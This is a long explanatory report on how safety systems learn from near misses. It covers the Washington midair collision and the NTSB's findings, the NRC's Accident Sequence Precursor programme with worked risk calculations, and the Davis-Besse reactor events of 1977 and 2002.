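An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had seen it, if he knew it was far away and not an immediate threat. The NTSB thought the instructor on the accident flight had probably developed the same habit. A controller heard the same words whether or not the pilot had seen the airplane, so visual separation appeared to succeed on some flights when nobody was using it.

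The tower's conflict alarm, by contrast, often sounded when there was no danger. In the 30 minutes before the accident, it was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. Earlier research cited by the NTSB estimated that 81% to 87% of such alarms are nuisance alarms, and controllers who hear many of them may respond poorly to a real one. The alarm sounded about 26 seconds before the collision, and the controller responded about six seconds later by asking whether the helicopter crew could see the jet.

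Controllers had practical reasons to keep using visual separation. Applying the standard distances would have added to their workload, because they would have had to hold helicopters back and sometimes tell airliners to abandon a landing. The other way to relieve the pressure was to accept fewer arrivals. The facility that handles approaching traffic asked for this in 2023, but its manager told investigators that the request was not passed higher up because it was "too political."

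### The findings and the FAA's response

In January 2026 the NTSB named the FAA first in its probable cause for the collision. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review routes and data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation.

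It also attributed the collision to the helicopter crew's failure to see and avoid the jet, the tower team's performance under a high workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters that night, although enough staff were present to divide the work.

Two of the board's 50 recommendations directly address the uncounted near misses. The board recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them, and that it promptly notify everyone involved in one. A common definition would let analysts compare airports and track the number of encounters over time. Prompt notice would let operators investigate while the data still exist.

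The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. On 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB's urgent recommendations, it removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. It also stopped using runway 33 during the limited helicopter operations it still allowed nearby. The NTSB judged that these measures went further than it had asked. The FAA then used pooled data to look for similar conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes, but left Washington out of the study. In January 2026 it told the NTSB that it had since analysed Washington in depth, but it had not given the board the results by the time of the final report.

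Close encounters have continued. An airliner abandoned its landing on 1 May 2025 after an Army helicopter climbed near the Pentagon, and the two came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically, ARLnow reported. In 2026 an airliner and the Marine One presidential helicopter passed about 0.82 nautical miles apart horizontally and 700 feet vertically, according to a preliminary estimate in an NTSB report. Airways points out that the vertical distance alone would meet the required minimum, yet the event appears in the report under the heading "Loss of Standard Separation." The encounter would not have counted among the 15,214, because the aircraft were more than 400 feet apart vertically.

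### Legislation

Congress has argued mostly about equipment. Most aircraft broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, and pilots with ADS-B In can use those broadcasts to see the traffic around them. The jet did not have ADS-B In. Its older collision-avoidance system announced only "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before the collision, and was designed not to tell pilots to climb or descend so close to the ground. In an NTSB simulation, a system using ADS-B In would have given the first warning 59 seconds before the collision, with the helicopter's direction and distance.

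In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require wider use of ADS-B. The Pentagon then withdrew its support, citing costs and security. Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* reports that the House voted 264 to 133 in favour in February 2026, one vote short of the two-thirds its fast-track procedure required.

In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10. It also covers helicopter routes and controller training, and the NTSB said an amended version would address all its recommendations if the agencies completed the required work. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that victims' families objected that the bill relied on technology that was not ready to install and that airlines would ask for waivers. Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the leading supporters of the ROTOR Act, thought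 the ALERT Act's requirement for ADS-B was not clear enough.

On 17 November 2026 Cruz and Cantwell announced a deal to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. Negotiators had not yet agreed on the rules for military aircraft, according to the Salina Post's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). Cruz said he believed Congress could pass the bill before the end of the year.

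## The Accident Sequence Precursor program: scoring reactor events by how close they came

The FAA had recorded thousands of encounters between aircraft at Washington, but had no standard measure of how close each had come to a collision. The NRC has had such a measure for reactors since 1979. Analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimate the probability that an event or equipment fault would have damaged the reactor core. They can compare a storm in South Carolina with a faulty valve in Texas, and add up the probabilities for a year.

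The method comes from the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear plants. Such an assessment lists the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and gives each a probability. According to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a committee that reviewed the study for the agency recommended in 1978 that analysts apply the method to actual events. The programme began in the summer of 1979, a few months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Sattison writes that the accident made the work urgent because people wanted to know how close other plants had come to a similar accident.

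### An event tree for a loss of outside power

A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. Pumps have to carry this heat away, and most of them need electricity. If the plant loses its connection to the grid, diesel generators should start automatically. If they fail too, the crew has limited time to restore power before the core overheats.

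Analysts draw these steps as an event tree, which branches wherever equipment or people can succeed or fail. The tree below is for a hypothetical plant with two generators. Each generator has a 3% chance of failing when needed, and the crew has a 10% chance of failing to restore power in time.

| Generator A | Generator B | Power restored in time? | Probability | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | 0.97 | Safe |
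| Fails | Works | Not needed | 0.0291 | Safe |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | 0.00081 | Safe |
| Fails | Fails | No | 0.00009 | Damaged |

The probability in the last row is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or 9×10⁻⁵, so once this plant has lost outside power, it has about one chance in 11,000 of core damage. If the plant loses outside power once every 70 years on average, this sequence adds about 1.3×10⁻⁶ a year to its core damage frequency. A full assessment repeats the calculation for every event that could start an accident and adds up the results.

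The multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently. If both had received the same contaminated fuel, generator B would be much more likely to fail once generator A had. Analysts call failures that share a cause in this way common-cause failures. If B's chance of failing after A rose from 3% to 10%, the probability of core damage would more than triple.

The 3% comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from "generator A fails" to everything that could cause the failure. Some causes are outside the generator itself. In 2024, the NRC counted a precursor at the Catawba plant in South Carolina because a controller had failed on the ventilation fan for a generator's room.

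Models of real plants are very large. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) report that the model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 309 event trees, 4,260 fault trees and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. They complain that only highly specialised experts can attempt to understand such models fully.

### The two scores

To score an event, an analyst treats the failures that occurred as certain and gives everything else its ordinary probability of failure. Suppose the invented plant loses outside power while generator A is broken. The core is then damaged only if generator B and the crew both fail, so the probability of core damage is 0.03 × 0.1, or 3×10⁻³. This probability, given the event that occurred, is called the conditional core damage probability.

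A similar event happened at Catawba 2 in February 1996, when a transformer short-circuited during a storm and the plant lost outside power. Both generators started, but one could not supply its part of the plant until operators closed a circuit breaker 2 hours and 25 minutes later. The NRC scored the event at 2×10⁻³, or one chance in 500. The invented plant's result is close to this only by coincidence.

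The score measures how much protection was left during an event, so analysts give equipment that worked its usual probability of failing. They therefore counted the generator that worked at Catawba as one that could have failed. If they treated every success as certain, every event without core damage would score zero.

Many faults come to light in a test, with no emergency at all. For these, analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability, which is the probability of core damage that a fault added over the time it was present:

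increase = (frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × time.

Suppose that the invented plant's core damage frequency, from all causes, is normally 2×10⁻⁵ a year. A test then shows that generator A has been unable to run for the past 90 days. With A broken, a loss of outside power would lead to core damage with a probability of 3×10⁻³ instead of 9×10⁻⁵. At one loss of power in 70 years, this adds about 4×10⁻⁵ a year, which brings the core damage frequency to 6×10⁻⁵. Over 90 days the increase is

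(6×10⁻⁵ − 2×10⁻⁵) × 90/365 ≈ 1×10⁻⁵,

or one chance in 100,000.

Two faults that overlap briefly can add more risk than one long fault. If mechanics had also taken generator B out of service for one of those weeks, the plant would have had no generator, and a loss of outside power would have led to core damage one time in ten. That week would have added about 2.7×10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage, nearly three times as much as 90 days with only A broken. Analysts therefore search up to a year of the plant's other reports for overlapping faults.

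Analysts also have to decide when a fault began. In one of the NRC's examples, a generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it had been unable to work since it last passed. If an event includes both an emergency and a lasting fault, they calculate a score for each and keep the higher one.

The NRC sorts the results by size:

| Score of at least | Chance of core damage | Name |
|---|---|---|
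| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

In the invented plant, nine days with a broken generator would be enough to reach 10⁻⁶.

The lowest threshold is 10⁻⁶, but for an event that shuts the reactor down, the NRC uses the score the plant would get for permanently losing its normal supply of cooling water or its main means of getting rid of heat, if that score is higher. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the count, but it can also exclude an event that scores higher than one that counts. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor in Louisiana and took 41 minutes to put out. The event scored 6×10⁻⁶, below that plant's threshold of 1.8×10⁻⁵, so it was not a precursor. A faulty relief valve at South Texas 1 in the same year did count, with a preliminary score of only 3×10⁻⁶, because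 the threshold for faults without a shutdown is always 10⁻⁶.

### From event reports to precursors

Reactor operators must report events to the NRC in a standard format, the licensee event report. Since 1984 they have had to report every reactor trip, or rapid shutdown, in detail. The penalties for failing to report are severe, and the NRC's resident inspectors would probably notice an omission. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute." Analysts can therefore calculate a meaningful rate of precursors per reactor-year. They cannot calculate a comparable rate from pilots' reports to NASA, because those are voluntary.

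Safety systems usually consist of two or more duplicate sets of equipment, called trains, and operators do not normally have to report the failure of only one. Analysts find some of these failures in inspection reports instead.

The Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports for the NRC. It keeps those that describe events such as a loss of outside power, a shutdown with complications or the failure of a safety system. Reviewers can also keep a report if they judge from experience that the event could have led to core damage.

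*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers 165 reports from operators. Screening removed 141 of them and left 24 to analyse. Sixteen of these did not describe precursors. The other eight accounted for nine precursors, because one report concerned a generator failure that affected both reactors at Susquehanna, in Pennsylvania.

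The tenth precursor was a generator failure at Waterford during a 24-hour test in October. It had no event report and entered the count only through an inspection finding. Six of the ten precursors involved faults in emergency generators or their supporting equipment, and these faults had lasted 93 to 274 days.

Most of the ten have no exact score. If inspectors have already assessed a fault caused by an operator's poor performance, the precursor programme usually adopts their result, which is a colour. Seven of the ten were "white", which means a score between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

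The programme also scores faults for which nobody is to blame. When a generator failed at Sequoyah, in Tennessee, in 2023, the NRC found no fault with the operator's performance, so the inspectors gave no final score. Precursor analysts then calculated their own scores, 1×10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5×10⁻⁶ for the other. The FAA's reviewers at Washington, by contrast, had looked mainly for broken rules.

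### What a flat trend can show

Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began, and finds no trend in their yearly rate. The p-value was 0.6, meaning a constant rate would produce a trend at least this strong about 60% of the time. The NRC requires 0.05 or less before it recognises a trend. Hunter concludes that operators' risk management is "effective in maintaining a flat or decreasing risk profile."

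The test is too weak to support this conclusion alone. With about seven precursors a year, it would have had only about an even chance of detecting a rate that climbed steadily and doubled by the end of the decade. The total of ten for 2024 isn't informative either, because if the average is 7.4, ten or more will occur by chance in about one year in five.

Counting precursors also gives a white finding the same weight as a near disaster. Two important precursors, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the risk from all 74. Hunter therefore also tracks an index that adds up the scores, and it shows no trend either (p = 0.7). But most of the index comes from those two events. Two events in ten years are compatible with a true average anywhere from one in 40 years to seven in ten years, so a large change in the frequency of important precursors could easily go unnoticed.

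An earlier NRC report counted 149 precursors from 2008 to 2017, about twice as many as in 2015 to 2024. The two periods share three years, so the difference between the years they don't share is even greater. Chance could not plausibly explain a difference this large, and reactor closures explain only a small part of it. Precursors probably did become less frequent before the flat period.

Trends in smaller groups of precursors are hard to interpret, whether or not they are statistically significant. Hunter tested nine sets of precursors and found one trend, a decrease at boiling-water reactors, with a p-value of 0.05. If nothing had changed in any set and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one result at that level. There were 16 precursors involving generator failures in the last three years, equal to the highest three-year total in the programme's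 history, but there was no statistically significant trend over the decade. The increase still deserves attention because a plant that has lost outside power depends on its generators.

A national trend can also hide a problem at one plant. The United States had 95 operating reactors in March 2026 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). At recent rates, a single reactor would have a precursor about once every 13 years. The South Texas site, which has two reactors, had one precursor in its history up to 2023 and then three in 2024. The NRC put South Texas 2 among five reactors that needed extra inspection after their performance in 2025.

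On the same day in June 2026, the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (2026). The report to Congress covers significant precursors, which are events scored at 10⁻³ or higher. It lists no event at a commercial reactor for fiscal 2025, so probably none reached that threshold that year.

### The rule changes of 2026

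The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations, and this would change the precursor count if operators had to report different events. Power Magazine describes one package of proposals that would affect nearly every phase of a nuclear project. The changes in the NRC's 2026 summary include new hearing procedures, quicker reviews of demonstration reactors and an end date for outdated rules on aircraft impacts. None of these alters which reactor events an operator must report. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* describes a separate proposal that does cover event notifications, but the precursor program does not use security reports.

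Changes to inspection could affect the count more. Under President Trump's 2025 Executive Order 14300, the NRC is also planning to change its oversight of operating reactors. About half of the precursors of the past decade came from inspection findings. If inspectors looked at less equipment, the programme could still score anything that operators reported, but it might miss a failure like the one at Waterford, which had no event report.

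### The estimate for 1969 to 1979

Analysts can also use precursor scores to estimate how often core damage should occur. If 1,000 events each had one chance in 1,000 of ending in core damage, we should expect about one accident among them. They therefore add up the scores and divide by the number of reactor-years.

The programme's first report, published in 1982, drew on about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. Sattison gives the resulting estimate of core damage frequency as 2.3×10⁻³ per reactor-year, or one accident in about 430 reactor-years. At that rate, today's American reactors would have one every four or five years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, about 14 times lower.

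The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had founded after Three Mile Island, objected that the estimate for the 1970s was much too high. There was good reason to doubt it, because the analysts had one standard set of event trees for each of the two main reactor types, and these mostly ignored differences between plants. The NRC now accepts that such simplified calculations may have overestimated the risk of some events. But it also thinks the number of precursors in the 1970s and 1980s was probably too low, because the screening usually discarded equipment failures that left a backup working. Later experience showed that some of these failures would have exceeded 10⁻⁶.

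Much of the disagreement concerns a few events. In 1975 an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle at Browns Ferry, in Alabama, started a fire that disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. In 1978 an instrument failure at Rancho Seco, in California, cut off the main water supply to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. False readings then led operators to believe the steam generators still held enough water, and the generators boiled dry. The NRC scores these events at 0.4 and 0.3. Together they make up about 70% of the combined score of all significant precursors from 1969 to 1979, excluding the Three Mile Island accident. Scoring both at a tenth of those values would cut the total by more than 60%.

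Another difficulty is whether to include Three Mile Island. The NRC gave it a score of 1 because core damage occurred. Wheatley and colleagues object that this gives the accident too much weight, because the relief valve that stuck open might have closed and the same circumstances would not always have led to core damage.

The accident was also too little evidence to settle the argument about the estimate. Wheatley and colleagues' figures imply that American reactors had run for about 860 reactor-years by the end of 1979. One accident in that time is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 3×10⁻⁵ to 6×10⁻³ per reactor-year, a range that includes both the programme's estimate and one many times lower.

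There is less doubt that the risk fell afterwards. The NRC lists 41 significant precursors from 1969 to 1979, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one since, the corroded vessel head at Davis-Besse in 2002. Sattison warns against inferring overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because the screening, models and methods changed. Those changes make the size of the improvement uncertain, but they would have to be very large to explain a fall from 41 to one.

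### Events outside the model

An analyst can score an event only against sequences already in the model. A 1999 flood in France shows why this limitation matters.

On the night of 27 December, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dykes around the Blayais nuclear plant and cut some of the plant's connections to the grid. Water spread through underground passages into rooms that held safety equipment. At one reactor it disabled two of the four pumps that supplied essential cooling water, and at two reactors it disabled pumps for injecting emergency water into the core. The diesel generators worked, and no core suffered damage.

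An analyst whose model did not include flooding could still have scored the event by treating the lost power lines and flooded pumps as certain failures and giving the remaining pumps their ordinary chances of breaking down. But those chances come from experience with dry pumps. The score would therefore have missed the main danger, which was that higher water could have disabled the remaining pumps together.

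In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. A tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators and electrical switchgear, and three reactor cores melted. The same tsunami flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, but one of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and the operators there managed to keep the cores cool.

Wheatley and colleagues show how much a single flood can change an estimate. They used the record of past events to calculate a combined core damage frequency for Japan, South Korea and India. It is about 1.4×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year without the events of 2011 and nearly ten times higher with them. The event scores are rough because the researchers converted them from an international severity scale, but conversion error is unlikely to explain most of a tenfold difference. Either the estimate based on the other events alone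 was far too low, or the region was very unlucky.

The same researchers say that every major nuclear accident had a forerunner, but anyone who searches thousands of event reports after an accident is likely to find a similar event. Blayais is a better example than most because the similarity does not depend on a detail of the equipment. In both countries, water got past a plant's defences and disabled several safety systems at once.

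American models have covered more hazards over time. The NRC has included earthquakes in its scores for faults since 2018 and high winds since 2020. In 2024, however, most of its models still left out fires and floods that start inside the plant, although the event with the highest score on the NRC's list was a fire inside the Browns Ferry plant. Analysts have to judge such fires and floods separately, using whatever other studies exist for the plant in question.

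The usual reply is that surprising events help to correct the model. Sattison argues that if analysts cannot fit a noteworthy event into a model, the model may be inadequate. Improving the models is one of the programme's official aims. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models missed 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. This is a serious criticism of the models, but it also shows that the programme can recognise precursors that its models miss.

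There is some evidence that the corrections work. In 1990 the program identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because analysts lacked the information or a practical way to score them. In 1997 it identified five precursors and set aside no events. Between those years, analysts replaced models of whole classes of plant with models of individual plants and added new kinds of accident, such as a burst steam generator tube. Changes in screening and a fall in the number of events may also have contributed to the improvement.

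But this kind of correction can happen only after an unexpected event, and it prevents an accident only if that first event is mild. People at other plants also have to apply the lesson. After the flood at Blayais, the French reviewed flood protection at all their nuclear plants and strengthened it where necessary. Eleven years after Blayais, most of the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi were still in basements. The American programme scores only domestic events, so a flood like the one at Blayais would have to enter the NRC's models some other way.

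## Davis-Besse in 1977 and 2002: two warnings from one reactor

A precursor at one plant protects other plants only if somebody notices it, understands it and tells them. This process failed twice at Davis-Besse, a single-reactor plant on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. In September 1977 a valve stuck open there, and the operators turned off the emergency cooling. Several engineers understood the mistake, but nobody warned operators elsewhere. Eighteen months later a crew at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, made the same mistake and ruined the reactor. In March 2002, after years without a proper inspection, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten nearly all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

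### Twenty-one minutes in September 1977

In a reactor of this type, water carries heat from the core to the steam generators at a pressure too high for it to boil. A connected tank, the pressurizer, holds water with a cushion of steam on top. Operators normally use the water level in this tank to judge how much water is in the whole system. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens. If that valve sticks open, the operators can close a block valve on the same pipe.

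The times below come from *Report on Depressurization Event* (1977), in which Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, reconstructed the evening of 24 September from alarm printouts and recorder charts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:20 | A false signal cuts off the water supply to one of the two steam generators |
| 21:35:18 | The control system isolates both steam generators. The reactor's water heats up and expands, and the relief valve opens and closes repeatedly until it sticks open |
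| 21:36:07 | An operator shuts down the reactor |
| 21:37:17 | Pressure has fallen to 1,600 pounds per square inch, and emergency pumps start automatically |
| 21:40:34 | An operator stops the emergency pumps |
| About 21:42 | Water in the reactor system begins to boil, and the pressurizer level climbs off the scale |
| About 21:55 | An operator closes the block valve |

The operators stopped the emergency pumps after little more than three minutes because the pressurizer level was rising, which suggested that the system had plenty of water. If the pressurizer fills completely, which operators call "going solid," no steam is left to absorb changes in volume, and a little extra water can cause a dangerous surge in pressure.

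But with a valve open at the top of the pressurizer, its water level no longer showed how much water the system held. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system turned to steam, which takes up much more room, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer. Similarly, when you open a shaken bottle of lemonade, the liquid rises up the neck while the bottle is losing its contents.

Luckily, the Davis-Besse reactor was running at only about 9% of full power, or 263 megawatts of heat, at the time. Just after shutdown, a reactor that has been running for a long time still produces roughly 6% of its earlier power as heat. At Davis-Besse this was at most about 16 megawatts, compared with about 170 after a long run at full power. The core could therefore boil away much less water before somebody closed the block valve.

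The valve had stuck because a relay was missing from its control circuit. The relay should have held the valve open until the pressure dropped by 50 pounds per square inch. Without it, the valve opened and closed every time the pressure crossed a single value, and the repeated cycling damaged it. The repair record filed with Babcock & Wilcox's account describes a search of every relay cabinet in the plant, which found another relay and ten fuses missing. Somebody had apparently removed them after the original testing. After the incident, the plant's owner, Toledo Edison, gave a training course of about eight hours.

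### The same mistake at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island, also built by Babcock & Wilcox, was running at almost full power when it lost its feedwater. The relief valve opened and stuck. The emergency pumps started, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
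|---|---|---|
| Power beforehand | About 9% | About 97% |
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
| Emergency cooling | Stopped by operators | Cut by more than 90% |
| Time until block valve closed | About 20 minutes | More than 2 hours |
| Result | No serious damage | Partial core melt |

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the emergency flow. It estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods, but it could not tell how much fuel had melted because nobody could yet see inside the reactor. Workers who examined it in the 1980s found that about half the core had melted. Almost all of the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant.

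Other problems had misled the operators too. A control-panel light went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve actually closed. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the computer that printed them fell more than an hour and a half behind. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

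These failures make it hard to blame the Three Mile Island accident mainly on one crew's incompetence. Two crews at different plants, trained on the same type of reactor, had responded to a rising pressurizer level in the same way. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse on the night of the 1977 event, makes this argument in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He recognised the stuck valve from a television report about Three Mile Island, and could not believe that the staff there had never learned what had happened at his plant.

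### Where the warnings stopped

In December 1977 the NRC published an account of the Davis-Besse event in *Current Events* (1977), its newsletter on operating experience. The account reported that a relief valve had stuck and explained that steam had pushed water into the pressurizer, but it left out that the operators had stopped the emergency cooling pumps. The NRC filed the event under "Valve Malfunctions" and wrote that, apart from the faulty equipment, the plant had worked as designed. The same issue had a heading for operator error, under which it described a worker at another plant who had left a valve open and sprayed water into the containment building.

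Babcock & Wilcox's report recorded when the operator stopped the pumps but did not comment on it. The rest of the report covered possible damage to the pumps, the fuel and other components. The most useful warnings were in separate internal memos.

Joseph Kelly, an engineer who had gone to Davis-Besse after the event, wrote to colleagues on 1 November 1977, proposing that the company tell its customers when they could safely stop emergency injection. The only colleague who replied had consulted the training staff and thought the operators had acted correctly given their training, which was accurate but also a reason to change that training.

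In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He proposed that operators keep the pumps running until the water was safely below its boiling point. The department that would have sent this advice to customers worried that it might cause reactors to go solid. In August the department put the question to another manager, who still had not answered when the accident happened seven months later.

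Warnings inside the NRC got no further. In January 1978 an official pointed out that a misleading pressurizer level could cause operators to stop the emergency pumps too early. His note went to other staff who reviewed licence applications, and the agency did not alert the plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had worked on Davis-Besse, spent months trying to interest his superiors in the plant's problems. He took his concerns directly to two of the agency's five commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission found that the NRC's main offices exchanged little information, and that the concern about the pressurizer "fell between the cracks."

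Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority power company, reached the same conclusion independently of the Davis-Besse event. More than a year before the accident, he worked out on paper that after a small leak the pressurizer level could rise while the pressure fell. Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's committee of outside advisers all received his analysis, but none of them warned the plants.

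Several people had identified this problem independently, and one of them had a real event to point to. Their warnings are therefore harder to dismiss as hindsight, even though a prophetic memo can be found after any accident and the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox must have received many warnings that came to nothing. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated. According to the President's Commission, the study's figures implied that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected by 1979.

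The objection about going solid was reasonable, and someone with authority had to decide which danger was worse. At both organisations, people who understood the problem wrote to colleagues who could not settle it or did not think it was urgent. After the accident, the NRC took about a week to instruct plants with the same type of reactor to keep the emergency pumps running until the water was well below boiling.

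### Making someone responsible for the lessons

In 1979 the NRC set up an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data to study events across the industry, and appointed Michelson as its first director. Sattison writes that, starting with the 1988 events, the office also did the first screening of reports for the precursor programme, using criteria that reflected regulatory concerns more than risk.

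The companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in Atlanta in December 1979. They had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, because an accident at any one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. The institute collects reports of events, decides which ones matter to other plants, and sends its members recommendations. Its inspection teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, then check whether a plant has acted on them. Babcock & Wilcox's customers had no such check in 1978, when nobody was responsible for making sure that lessons from Davis-Besse reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

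The institute cannot shut down a plant, but it can put pressure on the owner. It grades each plant and discusses the grades with the chief executives of the member companies, so a poorly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of its peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The institute keeps its reports confidential for much the same reason that NASA removes pilots' names: plants will be more open with inspectors if their answers do not end up in a newspaper. But because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily check whether the grades are right.

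American reactors became much safer over the following two decades, but it is impossible to say how much of this was due to the institute, because the NRC ordered changes to equipment, procedures and training over the same period. Davis-Besse had another serious event in June 1985, a loss of all feedwater, which the NRC followed up in *Issue 125*.

### Acid on the reactor head

The lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, called the head, was a dome of carbon steel about six and a half inches thick. A stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick covered its inner surface. Dozens of metal tubes called nozzles passed through the head so that control rods could move in and out of the core.

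The reactor's water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons and helps control the nuclear reaction. The acid is dilute, and the stainless steel lining resists it. But the nozzles were made of a nickel alloy that can crack after years under stress in hot water. Once a crack goes all the way through a nozzle, water seeps up to the outside of the head. There it boils off and leaves the acid behind, and concentrated, moist boric acid quickly eats through carbon steel.

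In early March 2002 workers were repairing a cracked nozzle during a refuelling shutdown when the nozzle moved, which meant solid steel was no longer holding it. After clearing away the acid deposits, they found a cavity, about the size of an American football, that went all the way through the carbon steel. Only the lining, which was never meant to bear the load, had been holding back water there at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, and it had begun to bulge.

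The corrosion had probably been under way for several years, and there had been signs of it:

- During refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000, workers saw boric acid on the head and did not remove all of it. By 2000 some of it was red-brown, the colour of rust.
- From 1999, deposits clogged the filters of radiation monitors in the containment building so fast that staff eventually had to change them every couple of days instead of about once a month. Tests found iron in the deposits.
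- Boric acid repeatedly coated the coolers that controlled the air temperature in the building, and workers had to keep cleaning them.

Staff had an innocent explanation for each of these. Joints above the head had leaked before, and acid from them could drip onto the head, where staff assumed it would stay dry and do little harm. The explanation was plausible, and partly true, because some of the joints did leak. But it gave people a reason not to clean the head and look at the metal underneath, the only way to find out whether the explanation was wrong. The steel structure over the head made inspection awkward, and the plant had repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings in that structure.

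In 2000 the NRC introduced a new set of performance indicators, covering areas such as unplanned shutdowns and the availability of safety equipment. Davis-Besse stayed green, the best colour, on all of them. One indicator covered coolant leakage, but the leak through the nozzles was dangerous because of where the water was going, and it was far too small to change the indicator's colour.

### The decision to wait until February

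In 2001, unlike in 1977, Davis-Besse did learn of other plants' experience. Early that year the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles. A nozzle cracked this way could break off and shoot out of the head, leaving a hole. In August the NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect by 31 December, or explain why they could safely wait.

FirstEnergy, which by then ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for the refuelling shutdown it had planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. After several meetings, the company offered to bring the shutdown forward to 16 February and take extra precautions in the meantime, and the NRC agreed.

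The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had played a large part in this decision. The agency's chairman rejected that finding and said the staff had judged the extra risk acceptable. The staff were also working from bad information. In a 2006 settlement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy paid $28 million and accepted that the government could prove that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the head and past inspections.

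The compromise delayed the inspection by about seven weeks, a short time compared with the years the acid had been corroding the metal. An inspection in December would have found a hole only slightly smaller. The shutdowns of 1998 and 2000 were better opportunities, because the reactor was already off and workers were looking at the deposits. But the decision still matters because it shows how the NRC weighed a known cost against an uncertain danger. Shutting down early would certainly have cost the company money. The argument for an early shutdown rested on cracks that nobody had yet found at Davis-Besse, because nobody had done the inspection that would reveal them.

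### A score that took three years

The NRC's precursor analysts calculated that the plant's condition had increased the probability of core damage by 6×10⁻³, or about one chance in 170. They issued the final analysis in March 2005, three years after workers found the hole (Reyes, 2005, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*).

The score accounted for the hole and for two other problems, a design fault in the high-pressure injection pumps and debris that could have clogged the sump at the bottom of the containment building. Analysts found that the debris included loose paint. The problems made each other worse because, if the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost its cooling water through the hole and the plant would have needed those pumps to replace it. Once their storage tank ran low, the pumps would have depended on water collected in the sump.

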